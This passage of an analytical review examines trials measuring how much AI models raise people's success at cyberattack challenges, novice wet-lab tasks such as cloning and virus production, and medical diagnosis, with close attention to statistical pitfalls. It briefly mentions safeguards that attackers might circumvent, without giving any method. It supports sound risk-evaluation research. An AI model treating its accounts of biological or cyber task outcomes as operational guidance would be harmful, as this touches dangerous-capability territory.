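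In this example, the model raised overall completion from 20 to 26 and had no effect on anyone after the first question. But among those who passed the first question, 40% finished in the control arm and only 32.5% in the assisted arm, which makes the model seem to hinder people in the later stages. Counting everyone who was in each arm at the start avoids this mistake, but it cannot show separately how useful the model was at each later stage. To measure that, a trial would have to start some participants partway through the chain.

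#### Refusals

In the RAND trial, half of the assisted participants met at least one refusal, and about a fifth of the assisted arm met a refusal and needed three or more follow-up messages. The result therefore applies to models with some working safeguards, and an attacker who knew how to get around them could gain more. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, the models ran without their safety classifiers.

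Aguirre and colleagues say that refusals reduced participants' efficiency, which is plausible, but the trial did not assign refusals at random. Participants who used the model more, or described the attack more openly, would probably get more refusals. Comparing people who got refusals with people who did not would therefore mix the effect of the safeguards with differences in how people worked. A third arm with the same models and no safeguards would allow a direct measurement of the safeguards' effect.

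### Why times among finishers can mislead

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even in a much larger trial, random assignment would not protect these comparisons from bias, because they leave out everyone who did not finish.

Some people would finish with or without the model. Others finish only because they have it, and they have no finishing time without it for anyone to compare. Suppose for simplicity that the model prevents nobody from finishing. Let *q* be the share of assisted finishers who would have finished anyway. If their average time is *t*₁ with the model and *t*₀ without it, and the additional finishers take an average of *t*ₕ, then the average times among finishers are

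$$\text{assisted} = q\,t_1 + (1-q)\,t_h \qquad\qquad \text{control} = t_0$$

The model's effect on speed is the difference between *t*₁ and *t*₀. The comparison among finishers also includes *t*ₕ, which depends on who the additional finishers are.

In this invented example, each arm has 40 people and an eight-hour limit. Ten people in each arm would finish anyway, taking four hours with or without the model. The model enables another seven to finish. In one version these seven work slowly and finish in seven hours, and in the other they get a usable answer quickly and finish in one.

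| | Control arm | Assisted arm, slow additional finishers | Assisted arm, fast additional finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 10 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Average time among finishers | 4.0 hours | 5.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Average time, counting everyone else at 8 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.8 hours |

If only finishers are counted, the model appears to make people 31% slower in one version and about 1.4 times faster in the other. Yet in both versions, anyone who would have finished without the model worked at the same speed with it. The bottom row counts everyone in their assigned arm, and the assisted arm does better there in both versions. Researchers can also report the share of each whole arm that had finished after one hour, two hours and so on, which avoids giving an artificial time to people who never finished.

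This problem may be worse for RAND's novice speed figure of 2.2 than for its other speed figure. Novices had the larger estimated rise in completions on the easiest chain, so their assisted finishers probably include more people who would have failed without AI. The 2.2 could therefore be too high or too low an estimate of how much time a capable novice saves. Aguirre and colleagues say only that it "may suggest a larger uplift for novices", and the data do not support a stronger claim.

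### What competitions can and cannot add

Competitions have had far more participants than any trial so far. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, held a 72-hour event called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 87 AI teams (about 73%) and 441 human-only teams (46%) solved at least one.

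The company's conclusions about experience drew the most attention. In the top 5% of the ranking, AI teams completed challenges about 4.1 times as fast as human-only teams. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, and attributes this to unproductive loops that their members lacked the fluency to stop. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reduced these findings to a simple contrast in its headline.

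Hack The Box also says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more challenges, and by that measure they gained the most. It uses "productivity illusion" to mean the combination of more solved challenges, slower work and little understanding of the results.

The slower times do not show that AI slowed these teams down, because Hack The Box measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge, as RAND did in its comparison of finishers. If AI let weak teams solve problems they would otherwise have abandoned, those late solutions would raise the AI group's average time even if no team worked more slowly. The middle column of the table above shows this case.

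The published speed figures also conflict. The company's report says that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. This may be because the company used medians, which a few very long times raise far less than they can raise a mean.

#### Ranks and ratios

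Hack The Box sorted teams into "early career" and "elite" by their final ranking in the competition. AI may have changed that ranking, so the labels do not reliably show how skilled the teams were before they used it. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could count as elite. The "early career" advantage of 3.2 times covers all active teams, including those at the top, so it does not measure the advantage for low-ranked teams alone.

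AI teams' advantage in solve rate over human-only teams fell from 3.2 times among all teams to 1.69 times in the top 5%. Hack The Box takes this as a sign that experts already have the ability AI supplies. But the ceiling on ratios that limited Anthropic's scores applies here too. If human teams already solve 24 of the 36 challenges, AI teams can solve at most 1.5 times as many. The best human-only team solved all 36, four more than the best AI team.

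Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each challenge and then averaging the ratios, so that popular challenges would not dominate. This gives great weight to challenges that hardly any human team solved. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve one challenge, while 6% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 6, which average 3.6, but the average AI team solves only about 1.3 times as many of the two challenges as the average human team.

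AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and human teams solved 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The gap was smaller, at 14.2 points, but the ratio of the AI teams' rate to the human teams' rate was higher.

#### How self-selection could produce the pattern

None of these calculations deals with the main weakness of the comparison, which is that teams chose whether to enter with AI. To see how this could affect the results, suppose that AI has no effect on speed. Some strong teams take one hour per challenge and the rest take four. The fast ones include professionals who build their own tools, and most of them enter as AI teams. Among weak teams, people with some training take eight hours and complete beginners take ten. Most of the beginners choose AI because they doubt that they could solve anything without it.

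| | Teams with AI | Teams without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: share that are fast | 80% | 20% | |
| Strong: average time | 1.6 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.1 times as fast |
| Weak: share that are complete beginners | 80% | 20% | |
| Weak: average time | 9.6 hours | 8.4 hours | 14% slower |

Differences in who chose to use AI could, on their own, make it appear to speed up experts and slow down beginners. Nobody has shown that this happened at NeuroGrid, and the gains there may well have been real, but the published comparison cannot separate a real effect from self-selection.

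Some evidence supports each half of the example. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one team at a major European event in October 2025 is said to have spent around $8,000 on AI use. A team with that budget probably has other advantages. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes participants who adopted AI systems before they understood them and in several cases seem to have run systems they could not fully supervise.

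In Hack The Box's next large competition, in 2026, AI agents were most common near the top of the leading 100 teams. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, from Hack The Box, counts registered agent accounts in 33 of those teams, including 17 of the top 25. The company says this association does not prove that the agents caused the stronger performance. Leading teams may adopt new tools first. Across the whole event, agent accounts earned 4.6% of the points.

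Comparing one year's competition with another does not solve the problem either. In Hack The Box's annual contest, the median solution came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. The company treats AI as a leading cause, alongside better preparation and reusable tools, and notes that the challenges and competitors also changed. Most of the fall, 586 of the 737 minutes, came between 2024 and 2025. The players whom Macaulay and colleagues describe noticed a step change in AI's abilities only around January and February 2026, so the timing fits poorly with agents as the main explanation.

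Teams labelled "human-only" may also have used AI. The organisers of a university competition for beginners told Macaulay and colleagues that they needed no AI policy because language models were not much help. An agent the researchers later built solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes. Where organisers do not monitor AI use, any use by supposedly unaided teams will make the measured effect of AI too small. Self-selection can inflate it, and nobody can say in advance which error is larger.

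Some studies have no suitable comparison group. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one inexperienced person with an AI agent attempted a reconstruction of the previous year's competition and tried to match the results of its 29 entrants.

Tang and colleagues offered an AI assistant to all 41 participants in their study and compared people with different backgrounds. People with little security knowledge but much experience with AI achieved competitive scores, while people with intermediate security knowledge and little experience with AI solved few challenges. The researchers conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. But they measured experience with AI by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with it, so this measure also reflects skill at solving challenges. Some groups were also very small, because the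 41 participants were spread over four levels of each kind of expertise.

The chat logs are more direct evidence of why access alone may not be enough. Skilled participants described the technical situation in detail, while weaker ones often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. Poor prompting could also have limited RAND's novices, who had to work through a chatbot too.

The idea that AI hinders beginners therefore has little support. In both the RAND trial and the Hack The Box data, less successful or less experienced people seem to gain at least as much as others in how much they complete. The two sources disagree about speed: novices with AI were 2.2 times faster in one, while weak AI teams were 12.5% slower in the other. Both figures exclude those who failed. Competition organisers could test the question properly at modest cost. They often have entrants' past results, so they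 could find teams willing to compete with or without AI, group them by earlier performance, randomly assign access to AI within each group, and count every team that started.

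## Trials in the wet laboratory

In a wet laboratory, people work with liquids, cells and other biological material. Trials there require participants to carry out a procedure, a step the written biology trials left out, and produce something that an instrument can measure. Few such trials exist. In the largest public one, by Hong and colleagues, AI models did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks, although novices with the models tended to get further before they stopped. A later study of the participants' notebooks and chat logs suggests that wrong advice was part of the reason completion did not rise.

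### Why doing differs from planning

Laboratory work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes muscle memory and sense memory in this category, and argues that people learn such skills from mentors at the bench rather than from text. A beginner can read that cells must be kept healthy and free of contamination, but written instructions can't easily convey what an unhealthy culture looks like under a microscope or which careless hand movement let the contamination in.

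An expert grading a written plan can point to the faulty line, but a failed experiment may show only that something went wrong, and only days later. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls the ability to work out what failed, and how to fix it next time, an essential skill that no textbook alone can teach. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can respond to a description of the failure, but the beginner has to know which details to describe.

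People can pick up some tacit knowledge online from videos that show how experienced people hold their tools and what good results look like. A trial that compares a chatbot with the internet therefore compares it with many such demonstrations, and a model that answers mainly in text may add little to them.

### Two small pilots

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a pilot with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a wet laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over about three days, each person tried to get common laboratory bacteria to make a particular protein, and an instrument then checked for the protein.

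On the first attempt, three of the five assisted participants finished, compared with one of the five in the control arm. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five assisted participants and one of the four remaining control participants succeeded.

After a second attempt, four assisted participants had finished. The paper gives a total of three for the control arm, but it reports only one finisher on each attempt, which makes two. Experts helped anyone in either arm who got stuck. This probably narrowed the gap, since more control participants had failed the first time and the control arm therefore had more to gain from the help.

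Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should record in detail where people fail rather than aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. For example, in their preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

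A trial with ten people can reveal a problem like the red button, since one clear case proves that it can happen, but it is too small to show how much a model helps overall. The argument against statistical testing goes too far, because a government deciding on safeguards needs some idea of the size of the effect, and a larger sample averages out many of the differences between people. The team suggests dividing a procedure into segments that people can start even if they failed the one before. This has fewer drawbacks and would show how useful the model is at each stage, which the cyber trials could not do.

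Anthropic's pilot was smaller still, with eight people. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) among the few earlier studies of hands-on work. If eight people are divided evenly, a result in the model's favour is significant by the usual standard only if all four people with the model succeed and all four without it fail. Even three successes against none would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A pilot of this size would usually fail to detect a doubling of people's chances of success.

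### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues report. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

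The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence. For safety, the team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody used the product of one task to make something dangerous in the next. Completing the core sequence therefore meant succeeding at three separate exercises rather than carrying one project from start to finish.

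The participants' only training was safety training and the introduction to AI that everyone received before assignment. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not study at home or ask another person for technical help.

These rules made the trial harder than real life in some respects, because even a lone novice outside the trial can read in the evening. It was easier in others, because the laboratory already had all the necessary equipment, which an attacker would have to find, buy and set up, and the team had simplified some tasks, particularly cloning.

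#### Blinding and preregistration

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the assessors did not. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check the assignment. Participants used pseudonyms, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment or analysis collected their samples. Staff measured samples from both arms in mixed batches. Most outcomes were instrument readings compared with a fixed threshold, which left much less room for judgement than grading a written plan.

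The team preregistered its main outcome, so it could not later pick whichever comparison came out best. It registered the full statistical plan after the trial began, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm.

After the study ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had given participants only small amounts of material. It based the new mark on what its own staff could achieve. The team did not yet know which participants were in which arm, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour one arm.

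The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the filters on the public products cannot explain a lack of uplift.

### How many people succeeded

The table shows the share of each whole arm that succeeded, along with the role each result had in the analysis plan.

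| Task | Control arm | Assisted arm | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | Preliminary task |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | Secondary outcome |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | Secondary outcome |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | Secondary outcome |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | Secondary outcome |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Main outcome |

Only four people in the assisted arm and five in the control arm completed the core sequence, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts give a more informative estimate of the difference in completion rates, with an approximate 95% interval from −10 to +7 percentage points.

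In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with the models and 12% without them. The results are hard to reconcile with that 15-point gain, but they do not rule out the predicted 2.25-fold increase, because a model could more than double a very low success rate and still add only a few points. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. This is reasonable if their earlier estimates relied on a large absolute gain.

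The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Based on the published percentages, 14 control participants completed cloning, nine completed virus production and five did both; in the assisted arm, the numbers were 12, 14 and four. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each arm would have completed both. The main result therefore depends on a few unusually capable novices. If chance had put one of the five control participants who completed both in the assisted arm, that arm would have had more successes.

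#### Cell culture

AI access came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, where the assisted arm's success rate was 1.25 times the control arm's (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). The team used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the models' favour. They chose it in advance because they wanted to know whether the models helped. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

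Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of assisted participants and 62.5% of control participants succeeded (p = 0.025). The team had planned this comparison as a supporting analysis. Attendance was not random, but 13 people missed the requirement in the assisted arm and 12 in the control arm, so a difference in dropout rates is not an obvious cause of the gap.

The number of tests is a bigger problem. With four secondary outcomes, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Hong and colleagues did not apply one, reasoning that each task reflects a different skill. That is defensible for a reader interested specifically in cell culture, but one looking through the table for any sign of uplift should apply the correction, and the result then misses the threshold.

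Assisted participants also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), and with fewer attempts. The comparison of times was a planned exploratory analysis. It includes people who never succeeded, counting their time up to the end of the study, which avoids the main weakness of RAND's comparison of finishing times in its cyber trial. The arms did not differ significantly in time on the other tasks.

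The gain in cell culture may account for some of the gap in virus production. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so more people in the assisted arm got the chance. Among those who passed cell culture, a little over a quarter of the assisted arm and a little over a fifth of the control arm went on to produce the virus. This comparison is no longer between randomised groups, but it gives little reason to think the models helped much with virus production itself.

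#### Progress through the steps

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also examined how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. A larger share of the assisted arm than of the unassisted arm completed every step except the last step of cloning. Assisted participants also started tasks more often. Similarly, AI mainly helped RAND's novices with the first questions of a cyberattack.

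The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be, because the steps are not independent. People can reach a late step only through the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to carry through to the end. The same people also attempted all the tasks.

The researchers' exploratory statistical model uses only the furthest step each person reached in a task, to avoid counting the same lead repeatedly. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that the AI models helped people get further. For every task, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers had also preregistered one milestone per task as a measure of partial success, and the assisted arm did better on every milestone except virus production.

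#### The pooled estimate

The team had not planned the analysis that produced its most quoted positive figure. After seeing low completion rates, it combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which lets evidence from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few, and allows for differences in skill between participants. The model estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI gives any benefit. The upper limit is the same as the main result's by coincidence.

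For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer assisted participants completed them. The estimate shows a benefit because the model gives weight to gains on individual tasks. This makes good use of sparse data, but it assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. Cell culture, where most participants succeeded, may be a poor guide to cloning, where most failed.

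Hong and colleagues conclude that the models probably do not increase success at a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. That limit applies to one task and not to a whole project. If a project has three tasks with independent chances of success, and AI multiplies each chance by 1.42, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by

$$1.42^3 \approx 2.9$$

The estimate for the trial's own core tasks was much lower than 2.9, but the higher figure shows why the effect on a longer project could be large even if the effect on each task is at most modest.

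### Why strong test scores brought little success

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. Yet novices with o3 and several similar models completed no more of the core sequence than novices with the internet. This may be because the novices lacked tacit knowledge, used the models poorly or received wrong advice.

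#### Missing tacit knowledge

Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that even benchmarks designed to cover practical laboratory skills miss many real-world complexities. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which also fits the idea that a lack of practical skill held them back. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from demonstrations than from text.

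The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it involves sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control arm succeeded, and this was the task where AI seemed to help most. The assisted arm did slightly worse at cloning, even though people can do important parts of the work on a computer. The opposite pattern would be more likely if tacit knowledge were the main thing the models could not supply.

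#### Poor use of the models

Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know the right terms, which details matter or what to ask next. METR notes that a trial measures the model's ability together with the user's skill in using it. The trial may therefore underestimate how much the model could help someone with more practice than the participants, who had four hours of training.

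Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest this loss can be large. Assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Part of that gap may be because the models tested alone were newer. But if a person with a model does worse than a similar model alone, the person must be losing or rejecting some of its correct answers.

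In the Active Site trial, some people hardly used the models and others used them heavily. Heavier users did not do clearly better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether greater use helped. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Between the second and eighth weeks, assisted participants came to think the models helped them less, while control participants became more convinced that a model would have helped.

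#### Wrong advice

Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had already noted in their paper that the models frequently made mistakes in the cloning task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined this more closely for the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, using chat logs, notebooks and other records to reconstruct what the assisted participants did.

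Before the hands-on part of cloning, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 assisted participants who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 people then succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect items and, according to their notebooks, often used them.

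| Stage of the cloning task | Assisted participants |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate for the hands-on part was 21% (12 of 56 people) on the original count and 41% (12 of 29) on the new one. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That is probably optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%".

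Counting only the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of wrong choices. A participant might use the right materials, fail because of poor technique, blame the materials, and switch to the wrong ones. This method would record a wrong choice, although the original problem was a lack of skill. Counting the participants who ever used a correct combination would help to show how often this happened.

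Participants could also make a wrong choice after good advice, by misunderstanding or ignoring it. The chat logs record what the models recommended, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that incorrect advice was frequent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA design from online databases but struggled to complete it.

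Wrong advice explains why AI failed to help with cloning only if control participants made these choices about as well without AI. Hong and colleagues reported that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. But they used the same coding that Rodriguez and colleagues found too generous, so both arms need the same correction. Still, 18% of the control arm succeeded, which shows that some novices could find a workable approach on the internet.

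#### What could change with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written prompts. This makes it harder to separate poor use from wrong advice. A newer model may correctly answer a vague question that an older model got wrong, even if the user has not become better at prompting. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift for this reason.

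Their expectation is plausible, particularly for cloning. But if tacit knowledge is the main barrier, improving the written advice will help less. Researchers could test this by giving another group a correct, expert-written protocol but no AI. If those participants still failed, a lack of hands-on skill would be the likely cause. If most of them succeeded, a model that reliably wrote an equally good protocol could produce substantial uplift.

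### The UK AI Security Institute's laboratory findings

The institute reports a much larger effect on written protocols for recovering a virus, which is work related to the Active Site tasks. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Like the 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues, this is an odds ratio, so it overstates how many times as likely success became. For example, if 10% of the internet group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% succeeded with the models.

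The institute has also checked selected AI-generated protocols in a real laboratory and found them feasible. This addresses one objection to written trials, that a grader may approve a plan that would not work. The check doesn't show that the novices who wrote protocols with a model could have carried them out.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the Active Site trial, assisted participants started more tasks and submitted their first requests for materials sooner, as one would expect if the models made planning easier. They then had to choose exact materials, notice errors and do the work by hand. A protocol that contains every essential component can count as feasible, yet the experiment can still fail because of one wrong item or clumsy step.

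The institute states that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. This is weaker evidence of uplift, because some novices in the control arm of the Active Site trial also succeeded at such tasks with only the internet. The institute says it aims to publish more of its research on how using a model affects success in the laboratory.

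## Medical trials with ordinary references as the control

Doctors and patients already look things up, so the obvious control arm for a medical trial is people using their usual references. In two such trials, models that did well alone gave their users little or no advantage. Later trials found clearer gains for doctors, but the assisted doctors still tended to score below the model alone.

### What medicine can test

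Medical cases have answers that experts can agree on, and researchers can release most of their data without helping an attacker. Other teams can then reuse the same cases and scoring to find out why a model failed to help. Refusals also complicate medical trials less than trials on weapons or hacking. This makes medicine a good place to check whether a model's score when working alone predicts how well people do with its help.

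The medical trials are better evidence of how knowledge passes from a model to a person than of how much uplift to expect in an attack. A participant can finish a written medical case in minutes, whereas an attacker can return to the model for months and learn from failed attempts. A health service also cares about average results across many patients, but a few additional successful attackers could matter even if the average novice gained nothing.

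### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 26 senior doctors and 24 doctors in training at the end of 2023. It randomly assigned half to use conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half to use the same resources plus GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

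For each case, doctors proposed three diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4 scored every part. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

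*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that that interval leaves room for a modest benefit. The odds of at least a partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval for this ratio ran from 0.9 to 4.0.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its adjusted lead over the control arm was 16 points (2 to 30). The interval is wide because the researchers ran the model only three times on the six cases. They had also refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors received no training in prompting. Even when working alone, GPT-4 relied on clinicians who had already taken the history, ordered the tests and written up the findings.

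Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped the doctors. The trial did not test this or any other explanation for the gap.

### Thirteen hundred members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Control participants could use any source they would typically use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service website.

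Participants imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of ten everyday scenarios. They chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the correct course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the list of relevant conditions. The team collected 600 responses in each of the four groups.

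Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users (1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of chatbot users' answers contained a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would.

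On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The first figure probably exaggerates their advantage over people, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. A model that lists many conditions has more chances to match than a participant who names one or two. The models' lead was much smaller on the course of action, where only one of five options could be chosen. Llama 3 chose correctly in 48.8% of cases, which was not significantly higher than the score of the people who used it.

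In the second trial, too, a strong model brought little gain, but how strong the model looks depends on the task. When choosing an action, even a user who copied the model's answer every time would often have been wrong.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues saved the conversations, which let them check whether a relevant condition had come up before the participant gave a final answer.

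| Cases in which a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of 18 to 32 points, happened during the conversation. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that the opening message in 16 of them gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about these details because patients may not know which ones matter.

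In one example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. It advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, since both messages mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. But only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. That missing detail may explain the different advice, although the model could have asked about it.

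Some errors were clearly the models' own. In one conversation, a model told a participant in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. The details people left out therefore don't fully explain the first drop. Participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did less to prompt the model to list other possibilities.

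The second drop, of at least 31 points for every model, came between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' answers. Participants were thus hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Simulated users did not reproduce these losses. When the researchers replaced the participants with a second model playing the patient, that model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results on each scenario did not predict how real people would do. Scores on medical exam questions were also poor predictors of real people's results.

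Novices in biology and cyber trials could lose information at the same two points. A model that asks better questions might reduce the first loss, and one that gives fewer wrong alternatives might reduce the second.

### Later trials with doctors

The gap between model and user can be expressed as the share of the model's lead over the control arm that assisted people gained:

$$\text{share gained} = \frac{\text{assisted} - \text{control}}{\text{model alone} - \text{control}}$$

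A share of zero means that access added nothing, and a share of 100% means that assisted people did as well as the model alone. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the share was about 11%.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial from the same group, had a different result with the same model. It covered 92 doctors' decisions about treatment and testing in five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, assisted doctors scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. Their score was close to that of GPT-4 alone, which was 43.7%. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, so the poor result on diagnosis did not arise simply because doctors could do little with an early chatbot.

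*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) compiles these results with others, including a study by McDuff and colleagues of 20 doctors and a specially trained Google model. The study measured how often the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten suggestions. Doctors who used the model improved by about half of its lead over unaided doctors.

#### A redesigned interface

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh and colleagues' cases but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. Without retraining the model, they instructed it at length to analyse the case, compare its reasoning with the doctor's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. Doctors pasted in the whole case, which avoided the problem of patients leaving out symptoms.

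The 70 doctors either saw the model's opinion first or gave their own answers before seeing it. Scores averaged 85% when the model's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the assisted doctors' scores.

As Everett and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint, the 75% is the score for doctors' first answers, given before they saw the model's opinion, rather than the score of a separate control arm. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at a case again. Gupta and colleagues' measure of revised plans has the same weakness. The comparison between 75% and 85% is better because it involves different, randomly assigned doctors. But the doctors who scored 75% knew that they could revise their answers later, and may have put less effort into the first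 ones.

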